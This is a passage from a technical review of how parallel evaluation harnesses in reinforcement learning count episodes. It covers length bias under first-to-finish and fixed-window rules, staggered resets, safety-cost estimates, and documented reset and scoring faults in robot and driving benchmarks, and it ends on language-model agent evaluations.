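| 4,096 | 4,096 × 1 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.41 s |
| 8,192 | 4,096 × 2 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.53 s |
| 16,384 | 4,096 × 4 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 1.44 s |

They chose 8,192 episodes, which keeps the noise to about 1.5% of the average score. Halving the noise would take four times as many episodes. Running 8,192 episodes one at a time on the CPU would take about 220 seconds. If the true failure rate is 10%, an estimate from 8,192 independent episodes has a standard error of 0.33 percentage points.

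They also split 8,192 episodes in four ways.

| Quota | Copies | Measured noise | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 256 | 0.019 | 1.651 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.015 | 1.664 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 0.026 | 1.664 |
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.027 | 1.659 |

The noise shows no upward trend as fewer copies play more episodes each. It should grow if episodes in the same copy resembled one another. The differences between the rows are about what ten seeds would produce by chance. If the true noise were 0.019, 95% of such measurements would fall between roughly 0.010 and 0.027.

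The experiment supports independence but provides no evidence about length bias, because every episode has 47 decisions. The copies all finish together, so any way of counting complete episodes would have given the same average.

He and Liu also use the same seed for every policy, so episode j of copy i has the same network conditions whichever policy plays it. Their system accepts a revised set of rules only if it improves the average score by at least 0.01, which is less than the noise of 0.026. The test can still work because both sets of rules face the same conditions, so most of the noise cancels when their scores are compared.

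Testing two policies on the same episodes can reduce the standard error of the difference between their failure rates. Suppose each policy plays 8,192 episodes, and one fails in 10% of them and the other in 9%. If the policies play separate random episodes, the standard error of the difference is 0.46 percentage points. If they play the same episodes and their outcomes differ in only 3% of them, it is 0.19 points.

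Pairing two policies' episodes by starting state requires a fixed list of episodes, because under the first-to-finish rule each policy would contribute a different set. If the quota is more than one episode per copy, the random numbers for each episode must also not depend on what happened in earlier ones. If a copy draws from one long random sequence, two policies that use different amounts of it in their first episode will start their second from different states.

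## What current libraries count during evaluation and training

Stable-Baselines3, LeRobot and ManiSkill each offer a way to score the same or nearly the same number of episodes from every environment copy. RLlib doesn't when it runs several copies, and whether TorchRL and RLinf do depends on settings or on code elsewhere in the library. Training logs have a related problem because they usually report whichever episodes have just finished.

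### RLlib counts the first episodes to finish

RLlib is the reinforcement learning library of Ray, an open-source framework for distributed computing. Its environment runner steps the copies and collects the episodes. When a caller requests a number of episodes, the runner resets all copies and steps them together. After each step it goes through the copies in order and adds one to a counter, `eps`, for every episode that has ended. The deciding line is

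`if eps == num_episodes: break`

All the copies share this counter, so the runner follows the first-to-finish rule. It drops the episodes still running, and its next call starts by resetting the copies. If several episodes end on the last step, the lowest-numbered copies get the remaining places, a tie-break that adds no bias of its own.

With one copy, the rule amounts to a fixed quota. With several, the bias depends on how many episodes the caller requests per copy. If the caller specifies neither steps nor episodes and RLlib is set to collect complete episodes, the runner collects as many episodes in total as it has copies. A copy with short episodes can contribute two or three of these while another contributes none, so the result can differ from scoring each copy's first episode.

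In the running example, where 10% of episodes fail at step 10 and the rest succeed at step 100, collecting 1,000 episodes from 1,000 copies gives a failure rate of 11%, close to the true 10%. If the policy instead fails half the time, with the same episode lengths, about 1,000 failures finish before the first success, so nearly all the counted episodes are failures. The error can be much larger for policies that fail often, as many do early in training.

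A caller can also request a number of steps. The runner then reports the episodes that finish within those steps and continues the unfinished ones in the next call. Successive calls form one long window, so the bias in the overall average shrinks as the run goes on, unless the caller forces a reset on each call.

If the runner receives a crash signal from a simulation step, it resets every copy and restarts the call, discarding the episodes that had already finished. When collisions sometimes crash the simulator, the average includes only calls without such a crash, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

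In *Controlling the exact number of episodes performed in a VectorEnv*, the RLlib user loicsacre wanted to divide 20 prepared starting states among four copies, five to each. No combination of settings in that older version could enforce this quota. A reply suggested writing a separate evaluation loop or using a callback to set the starting states. Under a first-to-finish rule, the callback alone would not be enough, because the slowest starts might never be scored.

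A second limit can end an evaluation before it reaches the requested number of episodes. In *Inconsistent number of episodes with 'evaluate'*, leo593 requested 100 episodes of a pole-balancing task from an older RLlib command and got 50 to 55, because the command stopped by default after 10,000 steps. With a single copy of the environment, such a cap reduces precision but doesn't bias the average, as long as no episode can run longer than the cap. If several copies shared the cap, it would act as a fixed window.

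### TorchRL leaves the choice to its collector

TorchRL is PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.collectors._evaluator*, the Evaluator takes the number of complete episodes to collect, ten by default, and passes it to the collector, a separate component, as `trajs_per_batch`. It then averages the rewards and lengths of the episodes the collector returns.

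This guarantees that every scored episode is complete, but the collector determines which episodes the Evaluator receives. Selection matters only when there is more than one copy. The result is then unbiased if the collector assigns the ten places in advance, and biased if it fills them in the order episodes finish. The Evaluator's code works with either method, so it isn't evidence of bias.

The Evaluator's settings affect which episodes the average covers. By default, it resets the collector before every evaluation, but when it runs in a separate process, it keeps drawing from the same stream of episodes without a reset. If the collector carries over unfinished episodes, an evaluation just after a policy update could include episodes that began under the old policy.

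A third mode runs the evaluation through Ray and does not pass on the requested number of episodes. If the Ray worker returns no episode length, the Evaluator reports the step limit instead, so someone checking for length bias could conclude that every episode ran to the limit.

### RLinf uses a window that can act as a quota

RLinf is a framework for training and testing robot policies. Its *LIBERO Evaluation* explains how to run the LIBERO benchmark, whose main task suites each have about 500 starting states. The harness runs for a fixed number of steps and reports the success rate over the episodes that finished. This is the fixed-window rule, but the recommended settings can turn it into a fixed quota.

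For users with limited memory, the guide suggests 128 copies, a limit of 480 steps per episode and a window of 1,920 steps. Its total of 512 episodes, four per copy, is correct only if every episode lasts the full 480 steps. The sample configuration switches on `ignore_terminations`, which makes the episodes equal in length, so the window has no bias towards short ones. Twelve of the 512 episodes have to repeat a starting state, which can shift the success rate by at most 2.3 percentage points.

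Without that setting, episodes that succeed quickly could leave time for extra episodes. The robot arm from earlier succeeds at step 50 in 60% of episodes and otherwise fails at step 100. Over a window of four time limits, its measured failure rate would be 37% instead of 40%.

The guide's other option uses 500 copies and a window equal to one time limit, so that each copy runs exactly one episode. Its sample configuration leaves auto-reset on, marks it as optional, and doesn't mention `ignore_terminations`. If a success ends the episode under these settings, the copy can restart and finish another episode within the window. The robot arm's failure rate would then be measured as 29.4%. Ignoring terminations here as well would prevent these early restarts.

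### When 405 episodes become 416

The number of saved episodes can show which rule a harness followed. In *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On CALVIN, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, they requested 15 episodes for each of 27 tasks, 405 in total, and ran five at a time. The result files commonly contained 408 to 416 episodes, because several episodes could finish at once and the harness saved them all.

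The harness keeps every episode that ends on the last step, whatever its outcome. The score is the average of the 27 task rates, so a task with 17 episodes has no more weight than one with 15. Saving the extra episodes would therefore do no harm if episode length were unrelated to success.

On CALVIN, however, an episode stops at the first success and otherwise runs for all 360 steps. A quota of three episodes per copy would have given exactly 15 for every task, so the counts above 15 suggest that the harness stopped once the total reached 15 and dropped the episodes still running, which were more likely than average to end in failure.

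In the robot arm example with five copies, stopping once at least 15 episodes have finished and keeping all ties gives an average failure rate of 35.8% instead of 40%.

The same study's LIBERO tests are more exposed to this bias because they requested ten episodes per task from ten copies. If every task had exactly ten episodes, the average score over the 40 tasks would be a multiple of 0.25 percentage points. One reported run scored 77.6%, so at least one task must have had more than ten episodes, and at least one copy must have contributed more than one episode to that task.

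In LIBERO the time limit was 720 steps. Suppose a policy succeeds at step 100 in half of its episodes and times out in the rest. In about half of all runs with ten copies, ten successes would arrive before the first timeout, and the harness would report a 100% success rate.

These errors probably don't overturn the study's largest differences. For one model on CALVIN, the best layer scored 64.4% and the deepest 39.6%, and both used the same harness and time limit. Differences of a few points are less reliable, especially between policies that succeed at different speeds.

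### Failure rates in training logs

Engineers often monitor safety during training using the average over recently finished episodes, such as the last 100, and the share of resets caused by a failure. Both figures depend on which episodes have just ended, and right after a synchronized start only short episodes can have ended.

The next table shows 1,000 copies of the running example, logged every 25 steps. The policy doesn't change, and its true failure rate is 10% throughout.

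| Steps | Failures | Successes | Share of resets caused by failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 110 | 0 | 100% |
| 26 to 50 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 51 to 75 | 0 | 0 | no resets |
| 76 to 100 | 0 | 900 | 0% |
| 101 to 125 | 108 | 99 | 52% |
| 126 to 150 | 3 | 1 | about 75% |
| 151 to 175 | 0 | 0 | no resets |
| 176 to 200 | 0 | 810 | 0% |

None of these readings is near 10%, and neither is an average over the last 100 finished episodes. That average is 100% soon after step 10, 0% after step 100 and about 50% after step 110. The swings have the same cause as the sawtooth in the fixed-window rule, but they are larger because each reading leaves out most of the earlier episodes. They fade as the copies' episodes become less synchronized.

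In a walking task, the share of resets caused by falls starts at 100% and drops once the first robots reach the time limit. This drop can look like learning, but it happens even if the policy has not improved.

This early stretch can last many updates. *Staggered Environment Resets* trains a walking humanoid with a limit of 1,000 steps per episode and 64 steps per policy update. If all copies start together, the first 15 updates cover only 960 steps, so no episode can have reached the limit. Its cube-stacking task has a limit of 100 steps and uses eight steps per update. The first 12 updates can therefore include early successes but no timeouts, which biases the measured failure rate downward instead of upward.

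Failures and successes also span different numbers of policy updates. An episode that ends in a fall at step 30 spans one or two updates, while a 1,000-step humanoid episode spans about 16. If the policy is improving quickly, the log counts failures of the current policy alongside successes that began under a much older one.

The share of resets caused by collisions also depends on what triggers a reset. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained navigation robots that could collide more than once before a reset. In their main setting, the first collision brought a penalty but left the robot in the same scene, and the second caused a reset. Suppose a robot collides in 10% of episodes and collides again in 30% of those. Changing the rule from one collision to two would cut the share of resets caused by collisions from 10% to 3%, with no change in how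 the robot drives.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their results by running separate evaluations in which any collision ended the episode and counted as a failure. In those evaluations, training with a budget of two collisions raised the success rate in an unfamiliar environment from 74% to 80%.

### Short rollouts and staggered resets

Synchronized copies also affect the data the policy learns from. Many training runs update the policy after each rollout, which is only a few steps from each copy. If every copy starts at step 0 and each rollout has K steps, the first batch contains only steps 0 to K − 1 of the task, the second contains steps K to 2K − 1, and so on. With a time limit of H steps, the cycle repeats after about H/K updates.

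A robot learning to grasp, lift and stack a cube may therefore see many grasps in one batch and none in a later one. By the time grasps return, the learning algorithm may have lost some of what it learned about them. Early endings and random starts loosen the synchronization, but this may take a long time.

*Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by starting the copies at different points in the task. The method divides them into about H/K groups and, before training, runs each group forward by a different multiple of K steps, using random actions or the untrained policy. Each later batch contains steps from across the whole task. A copy whose episode ends early waits until the next group is due for a reset, because many small resets are slow on a GPU.

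Random actions advance the simulation, unlike setting the step counters to random values, but they may leave the robot in a state that a trained policy would rarely reach.

The paper tested the method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on the cube-stacking task with H = 100. The table gives the number of simulated steps, in millions, needed to exceed a 75% success rate, averaged over three training runs.

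| Rollout length K | Synchronized | Staggered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.8 | 16.2 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| 64 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| 100 | 49.6 | 49.6 |

Staggering more than halved the training needed at K = 8 but made little difference at K = 16 and above. At K = 100 each rollout covers the whole task, so there is nothing to stagger. With rollouts of one, two or four steps, neither method reached the target.

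In a simpler experiment, an agent moved through 40 stages of a 200-step task. Each update used a five-step rollout, so all synchronized copies reset together every 40 updates. At those resets, the error in the agent's predictions of future reward jumped above 80, but with staggered resets it never exceeded 2.5. Accuracy on each stage fell below its earlier best by an average of 0.21 with synchronized resets and 0.015 with staggered ones.

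On the humanoid walking task, the two methods performed about equally. The paper attributes this to robots falling at unpredictable times, which spreads the copies out without any help. The method therefore seems most useful in long tasks with few early endings.

For evaluation, the paper used 128 copies and switched off early resets, so each copy ran to the time limit. The reported success rates therefore have no bias towards short episodes.

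### Safety costs from pieces of episodes

In safe reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses a safety figure to set how cautious the policy should be. An outdated or distorted figure can therefore make the policy more dangerous as well as mislead the engineer.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) studied this in two navigation tasks, one with a simple point robot and one with a car. In both, the robot has to reach a series of goals and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a hazard zone. The average cost per episode must not exceed 25.

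An episode lasts 1,000 steps, but each copy runs only ten steps between updates. With synchronized copies, new episode totals therefore arrive once every 100 updates, or five times in the 500-update training run. In between, the synchronized baseline reuses the latest total. This total has no length bias because all episodes are equally long, but it is out of date, and most of the cost in it came from earlier versions of the policy.

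Scaling up the cost of the current batch would not help while the copies are synchronized. Suppose a robot enters hazards only between steps 400 and 599 and has an average cost of 25 per episode. Eighty of every 100 batches would contain no cost, and the other 20 would give an estimated average of 125.

With staggered resets, every batch contains all parts of the episode. Lim and Yoo divide 2,000 copies into 100 groups of 20, each ten steps further into the task than the one before. They estimate the cost of a whole episode by adding up the groups' averages:

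estimated cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀,

where c_m is the average cost per copy in group m over its ten steps. If the groups average 0.25 each, the estimate is 25. All the actions in the sum come from the current policy, although earlier policies influenced where the robots were when the rollout began.

In this scheme, a copy whose episode ends early waits until its group's next reset. Each copy therefore contributes a fixed quota of one episode per 1,000-step cycle, however short the episode.

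Lim and Yoo also tested a safety margin, which they call tightening. They require the estimate, plus an allowance for sampling error and the influence of earlier policies, to stay below 25. The table shows their results with CPO, an algorithm that limits cost while maximizing reward, averaged over eight training runs.

| Resets and cost estimate | Copies | Point: cost | Point: reward | Car: cost | Car: reward |
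|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized, latest finished episodes | 2,000 | 55.5 | 15.1 | 65.9 | 29.1 |
| Staggered, sum over groups | 2,000 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 28.6 | 25.1 |
| Staggered, with margin | 2,000 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Staggered, with margin | 8,000 | 21.2 | 18.8 | 21.1 | 29.6 |

With the outdated totals, both robots ended training at more than twice the permitted cost. The staggered method brought the cost down to slightly above the limit of 25. Only the margin kept it below the limit, but with 2,000 copies the margin reduced the reward considerably. With 8,000 copies most of that reward came back, because more copies reduce the sampling error and allow a smaller margin.

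The first two rows differ in both the reset schedule and the cost estimate, so they don't show how much each contributed. For the point robot with 2,000 copies, the margin's allowance for sampling error alone lowered the cost from 27.1 to 17.4, while its allowance for earlier policies alone lowered it only to 25.8.

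## Reset and scoring faults that changed reported safety

In 2026, three research projects documented reset or scoring faults that changed, or could have changed, the safety figures of simulated robots and cars. The faults affected the state in which an episode started or what the harness counted against it. All three projects scored a fixed number of episodes, so these faults are separate from the bias towards short episodes.

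### A fall check that penalised success

VLA-Arena is a benchmark and public leaderboard for vision-language-action policies. It reports each policy's success rate and average safety cost, and readers take a lower cost to mean a safer policy. An episode's cost rises by 10 each time a hazard condition holds. The harness checks some conditions, such as the gripper touching an obstacle, at every step, but checks for fallen objects only once, at the end.

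In July 2026 the maintainers rewrote the scoring code and labelled the change a non-breaking bug fix. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) compared the two versions and found that the old one counted objects as fallen when nothing had touched them.

In the DynamicObstacles tasks, the error arose in three steps:

1. At a reset, the simulator placed each object at a random position and angle, and saved that pose as the reference.
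2. The official test procedure then replaced the whole scene with a stored starting state, but left the old reference in place.
3. At the end of the episode, the check compared the object's pose with the reference and recorded a fall if the object had turned too far.

A teapot could therefore stand upright where the test had put it and still count as fallen. The median gap between a teapot's real angle and the reference was 38 to 102 degrees, depending on the task. Mugs always started at the same angle, so their references were right. The check also read the four numbers that describe a rotation in the wrong order, which lowered the threshold for a turn about the vertical axis from 28.65 to 11.46 degrees. This error alone caused 17% of the false falls among teapots.

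The StaticObstacles tasks had a fault unrelated to the discarded reset. The files describing the objects set the reference height about 7 centimetres above the surface where the objects came to rest, and the check counted any drop of more than 5 centimetres as a fall. The check therefore recorded a fall for every object as it settled, before the policy had done anything.

Jiang isolated both faults with a robot that never moved. The old code flagged 1,352 of 1,560 teapots (87%), none of 1,560 mugs, and all 1,950 objects in StaticObstacles. The revised code flagged none of the 5,720 object checks, which included 650 from a third group of tasks.

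These false falls raised the cost of successful episodes only, because the old code checked for falls only when an episode ended in success. If it had checked every episode, they would have raised every policy's cost about equally. Instead, a policy that ran out of time had no fall cost added, however many objects it had knocked over. The false falls added an average of 6.85 to the cost of each success on levels 0 and 1 of DynamicObstacles, and 20 on level 2 of StaticObstacles. One policy on the leaderboard, a version of π0-FAST, produced unreadable actions in nearly half of its calls and failed all 2,800 of its test episodes, so the old code could never have added a fall cost to its results.

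### The share of false charges

To measure how much this affected working policies, Jiang replayed 400 episodes from each of three policies and compared every object counted as fallen with its true starting pose. The table shows what share of the fall cost in successful episodes was false.

| Policy | All tasks tested | DynamicObstacles, level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 78.6% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 45.5% | 77.3% |
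| π0 | 31.4% | 100% |

SmolVLA's overall share is based on only 22 false charges, and its 95% interval is 63% to 93%. The overall shares for the other two policies are low partly because Jiang counted cautiously. If an object already met the fall thresholds before the policy took over, Jiang put it in a separate class and did not count it as false. That class included 130 objects from StaticObstacles, 106 of which had not fallen when judged against their true starting pose. Counting those 106 as false raises the share to 75.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and 85.4% for π0.

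A policy with a high share of false charges did not necessarily have the highest total charges. In a later run on level 0 of DynamicObstacles, π0 succeeded in 89.4% of 500 episodes and SmolVLA in 36% of 600. Fall charges averaged 6.2 per episode for π0 and 3.7 for SmolVLA. SmolVLA was charged more per success, because 57% of its successes came on the two tasks with teapots, compared with 39% for π0. But π0 had the higher average per episode because it succeeded much more often.

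### What the revision did to the ranking

Jiang scored these same episodes with both versions of the code, so the robots' behaviour cannot explain any difference between the versions.

| Scoring | Average cost, π0 | Average cost, SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Old code without fall charges | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Revised code | 1.1 | 15.3 |

The old code makes SmolVLA look safer than π0, but the revised code makes π0 look much safer. Without fall charges, the old code shows no clear difference between them (the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.34 to 0.05), so the false falls account for the old ranking.

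Jiang also used the fault to predict costs on tasks that had not been used to find it. Before collecting new episodes on level 1 of DynamicObstacles, Jiang predicted that each success on a teapot task would add the average false cost measured with the motionless robot. The three policies' actual fall costs on those tasks were 2% to 7% higher than this predicted from how often they succeeded.

The revised ranking does not prove which policy is safer either. Successful episodes had almost the same cost under both policies, about 0.4, and nearly all of the gap comes from failed episodes, which had an average cost of 23.7 for SmolVLA and 7.0 for π0. Failed episodes ran for 300 steps and successful ones for about 100, so a failing robot had three times as long to touch things and accumulate cost. Length explains only a small part of the difference between failed and successful episodes, though.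 SmolVLA's failed episodes still had a cost of 7.9 per 100 steps, compared with 0.4 for its successful ones. Length here affects an episode's cost, not its chance of being counted.

The revision also left the wrong references in the code. The new check doesn't use them. It counts an object as fallen only if it has tilted by more than 30 degrees, so an object that drops to the floor and lands upright no longer counts.

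### How many published scores the fault may affect

The old code also had a broken hazard condition on level 1 of the StatePreservation task group. The condition was always true, and the code added its cost once per success. The average cost there was exactly ten times the success rate, so the "safety" column contained no information about safety. Of the 30 published leaderboard entries, 26 fit this pattern.

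Jiang found the faulty fall check in all 14 versions of the code that produce the pattern, although a match does not prove that an entry came from the old code. The package that users install still contained the fault at the time of the audit, as did 14 of the project's 18 public copies on GitHub. Jiang estimates that false falls make up about three quarters of the average matching entry's published cost on level 0 of DynamicObstacles. This estimate comes from a model because the leaderboard does not publish results for individual episodes.

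### Test roads that came from the training set

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars in MetaDrive with and without an extra reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. This reward was larger when the car's view matched captions about safe driving. Their main safety measure was the catastrophe rate, the share of episodes whose safety cost exceeds 100, four times the permitted 25.

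In a second paper, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) list four defects in the pipeline, which combined MetaDrive with Safety-Gymnasium (a collection of safety tasks) and OmniSafe (a training library).

One defect caused the test to reuse training scenarios. The training pool contained 10,000 road scenarios, numbered from 0, and the test specified numbers 10,000 to 10,049. The evaluation procedure replaced each number with its remainder after division by 10,000, so a request for scenario 10,007 loaded training scenario 7. The researchers confirmed this with one policy, which drove identically under both numbers.

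The runs did not record which scenarios each car met in training, so nobody can measure the overlap with the test. A rough calculation suggests it could be small. A million training steps, at no more than 1,000 per episode, make at least 1,000 episodes. If each episode drew its scenario at random from the pool, a car would have met at least about a tenth of the scenarios, or about 5 of the 50 in the test. The cars may therefore have gained little from familiar roads, but the measured rates still cannot count as results on new roads.

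### Traffic that changed at every reset

MetaDrive drew new traffic at each reset, even when the road and scenario number stayed the same. When the researchers ran one policy twice on the same scenario, the two runs differed at all 1,000 steps. With random traffic switched off, they were identical.

New traffic in every episode spoils a paired comparison because the two policies face different conditions, though it does not bias an average over many episodes. A simulator that ran several episodes in a row also kept some state from one to the next, so a result could depend on earlier episodes. The final protocol in Tetteh and Fleming's first paper fixes the traffic and creates a new simulator for each episode. Five episodes repeated this way gave identical rewards, costs and lengths.

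Replays also depended on the hardware. In the second paper, five replays on the type of machine that produced the original runs matched them exactly, while none of seven replays on other machines did. When researchers replay recorded actions to render new camera views or rescore the episode, the car may therefore end up in a different place than it did originally. The remedy was to reject any racing replay that failed a check against the original.

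The fourth defect concerned performance rather than safety. In nine racing runs, the CLIP bonus made up more than 99% of the logged reward, so the log mostly measured how well the camera images matched the captions. Once the researchers removed the bonus, the rewards overlapped with those of cars trained without it.

### Which driving comparisons survive

The first paper gives catastrophe rates under an earlier protocol and under the final one.

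| Setting | Earlier: no bonus | Earlier: with bonus | Final: no bonus | Final: with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30.0% | 35.0% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 28.3% | 26.7% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The bonus seemed to help most in the Medium setting under the earlier protocol, and only in the Hard setting under the final one. The earlier protocol used random traffic, one simulator for many episodes, 20 episodes per trained car and a pool of 100 scenarios. The final protocol used 50 episodes per car and a pool of 10,000. The trained cars also differed, so the table does not show how much any one defect contributed to the change.

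Chance may account for part of the change. In the Medium setting, the earlier protocol scored only 100 episodes for each method. Even if those episodes were independent, the difference between the two methods would have a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.

Methods can still be compared within the final protocol, because every method had the same overlap between training and test scenarios. The reduction in the Hard setting is 12.2 points (95% interval 3.2 to 21.8). The evidence that there was a reduction is stronger than the evidence for its size, because two sets of cars trained separately with the same configuration differed by 11.5 points on the four random seeds they shared. Some of the reduction may also come from cars that hardly drove. With the bonus, 28.6% of episodes had no safety cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2%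 without it.

The second paper's comparison of four training methods in the Hard setting is still valid for the same reason. Tetteh and Fleming tested every trained car on 200 episodes.

| How the training scaled the bonus | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 28.1% |
| By CLIP's confidence in the current image | 19.2% |
| By a constant | 17.6% |
| By confidence values recorded in another episode | 21.0% |

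A constant bonus did about as well as the confidence CLIP computed from the car's current view, so the lower catastrophe rate is not evidence that CLIP spotted hazards. The experiment was too small to prove that the two bonuses work equally well. Results with the constant bonus and with no bonus differed by 10.6 points (p = 0.036).

The absolute rates are not valid estimates for unseen roads. Three other kinds of evidence are also invalid: paired comparisons made with random traffic, replays that failed to reproduce the original run, and comparisons of logged reward between cars trained with and without the bonus.

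The length bias does not affect these driving results because each trained car drove a preset number of episodes, and neither a collision nor leaving the road ended an episode in this configuration.

### State carried from one episode to the next

EVT-Bench tests whether a simulated robot can follow a person described in an instruction. In *TRACE*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used it to test a safety filter that slows the robot down when a collision looks likely. They found that the benchmark's released evaluator did not fully reset the robot between episodes.

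The data left over after a reset included stored camera images, the state of the motion controller, the last action and the last planned path. A robot could therefore start looking for a new person while it still had the previous one in memory. The corrected evaluator clears all of this data at every reset. It also stops the robot when the planner fails, so the controller does not keep following an old speed command.

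Lyu and colleagues say that the leak shifted the results by "several points" in the two harder settings, one where other people look and move like the target and one where the instruction is ambiguous. They leave the released evaluator's numbers out of their comparisons, so it is unclear whether the collision rate shifted as much as the success rate, or in which direction.

Every counted episode should start from an independent draw. Such a leak breaks this rule, even when the evaluator counts a fixed number of episodes. Lyu and colleagues split the benchmark's 1,380 episodes into 30 parts and ran them separately. With the leaking evaluator, only the first episode of each part would have started clean. LeRobot avoids a similar problem by starting fresh for each batch.

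### Why only 74.6% of episodes ended the same way

Lyu and colleagues evaluated one trained policy in April and again in September with a newer version of the code. In the two evaluations, 74.6% of the episodes ended the same way. Both used the corrected evaluator, so this figure does not measure the leak.

Most of the disagreement seems to come from ordinary randomness. Three evaluations with the same code version agreed with one another on only 75.3% to 77.8% of episodes. The policy's calculations on the GPU vary slightly from run to run, and those differences grow as the robot moves. Evaluations that assigned endings at random, at the rates at which this kind of policy finished normally, lost its target or collided, would agree on about 43% of episodes.

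Whether an episode ended in a collision was more stable, with 90% to 91% agreement between evaluations. But because collisions are rare, roughly a third of the episodes that ended in a collision in one evaluation did not do so in the next. The overall collision rate varied much less, at 14.1%, 13.5% and 12.8% in the three evaluations, so the failure rate is far more reproducible than a list of the episodes that failed.

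This noise limits which improvements the benchmark can detect. Lyu and colleagues reran their main comparisons, evaluating both versions of the robot at the same time, and added pairs of identical versions.

| Comparison | Change in collision rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Filter, look-alike people, original evaluation | −3.96 |
| Filter, look-alike people, evaluated at the same time | −3.77 |
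| Two identical versions, evaluated at the same time | −0.29 |
| Filter, ambiguous instructions, original evaluation | −0.59 |
| Filter, ambiguous instructions, evaluated at the same time | −0.06 |

The filter's effect with look-alike people still holds. The smaller effect with ambiguous instructions had a p-value of 0.043 in the original evaluation but disappeared in the second. Two identical versions could differ by as much as 1.38 points, so evaluating each version once cannot establish an improvement of about a point.

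The benchmark's following rate is the share of all steps, pooled over episodes, in which the robot keeps the right distance, so longer episodes weigh more. In one episode, the robot without the filter collided at step 25, while the robot with the filter followed the person for all 300 steps. The first run contributes 25 steps to the following rate and the second contributes 300. The collision rate gives every episode equal weight. Because each evaluation ran the same 1,380 episodes, neither rate has the bias of a first-to-finish or fixed-window rule.

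### No before-and-after measurement of the length bias

No published study seems to have measured the failure rate of the same robot or driving policy under both a biased and an unbiased rule for counting episodes. The surplus episodes in Liu and colleagues' result files suggest that their harness favoured short episodes, but the study does not report the failure rate under a fixed quota.

A proposed change to the driving simulator PufferDrive is a close example because it describes the bias in real code. According to Vinitsky (2026), in *WIP*, the simulator calculated its logged rates, including those for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, by averaging the results of all finished episodes. An agent that had ten short episodes, each ended by a violation, therefore had ten times the weight of an agent that completed one long, clean episode.

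Vinitsky's change averages each agent's episodes, then averages across agents. Agents with short episodes still appeared in more log readings than agents with long ones. A further change the same afternoon addressed this by replacing each agent's average with a running average in which each new episode has a weight of 5%.

The size of the error depends on how often the policy fails. During training, the old code waited until at least as many episodes had finished as there were agents, much like RLlib's default. With one agent per copy, it would therefore overstate early failures about as much as that default does, slightly for a policy that rarely fails and heavily for one that often does. Averaging by agent removes this error once every agent has finished an episode. In the running example, that happens at step 100, and until then the log would still contain only failures.

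The message that introduces the change reports a successful test run with 64 agents, but no collision rates from before and after.

Reia and Fontanari made the closest controlled comparison, using a model of parallel processors with no agent. They compared counting every run that finishes within a time budget with counting only each processor's first run, if it finishes in time. The next table applies their model to an outcome with a true share of 25%, where runs with the other outcome take five times as long on average. It assumes a very large number of processors.

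| Time budget, in average run lengths | All finished runs | First runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 40.2% | 37.3% |
| 2 | 33.6% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 25.3% |
| 10 | 26.8% | 25.0% |

Counting only first runs does not help when the budget is very short, because the slow first runs are still missing. As the budget grows, the error from counting only first runs shrinks exponentially, while the error from counting all runs shrinks only in inverse proportion to the budget.

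Reia and Fontanari also found that the biased method can be more accurate with few processors, because it collects more runs, which reduces random error. When the time budget is five times the average run length, the two methods are about equally accurate at roughly 120 processors, if the finished runs behave like independent draws. With thousands of copies, as in many robot simulators, counting only first runs is clearly better in this model.

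The percentages in the table cannot be used to estimate the error in a published robot result, because that error depends on how long that robot's successes and failures last.

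## Parallel evaluation of language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or the controls of a game, and reading the results. Evaluators usually give it a fixed list of tasks, each with its own starting state and its own check for success. The evaluation harness opens a separate container or browser session for each task, and a worker that finishes one task takes the next from the list. (Papers on these agents often use "harness" for something else, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, which is also known as a scaffold.)

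Evaluations of language-model agents usually do not restart finished tasks automatically. A complete run scores every task a fixed number of times, so quick tasks cannot fill the sample with repeats. Episode length can still distort the score if someone reads it before the run is complete, or if a time limit or a crash ends some tasks early.

### Scores read before the run is complete

Until the last task ends, a progress display that divides failures by finished tasks covers only the tasks that finished first. The size of the error depends on how failed and passed tasks differ in length. *V-ICAL Bench*, in which models play 342 short game tasks from screenshots, reports these differences for its four best models. Every task has a step limit, and tasks that end before it are either early deaths (failures) or early successes (passes).

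| Model | Early deaths | Early successes | Reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 35.7% | 32.7% | 31.6% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 40.6% | 25.7% | 33.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 34.5% | 25.7% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 36.0% | 22.8% | 41.2% |

Episodes that reach the limit in these games usually pass, because some tasks only require the agent to survive and others continue after the agent has met the pass condition. The four models failed 624 of their 1,368 episodes. The percentages in the table correspond to 502 early deaths, which leaves 122 failures among the 500 episodes that reached the limit. The failure rate was therefore 24% for episodes that reached the limit and 58% for episodes that ended early.

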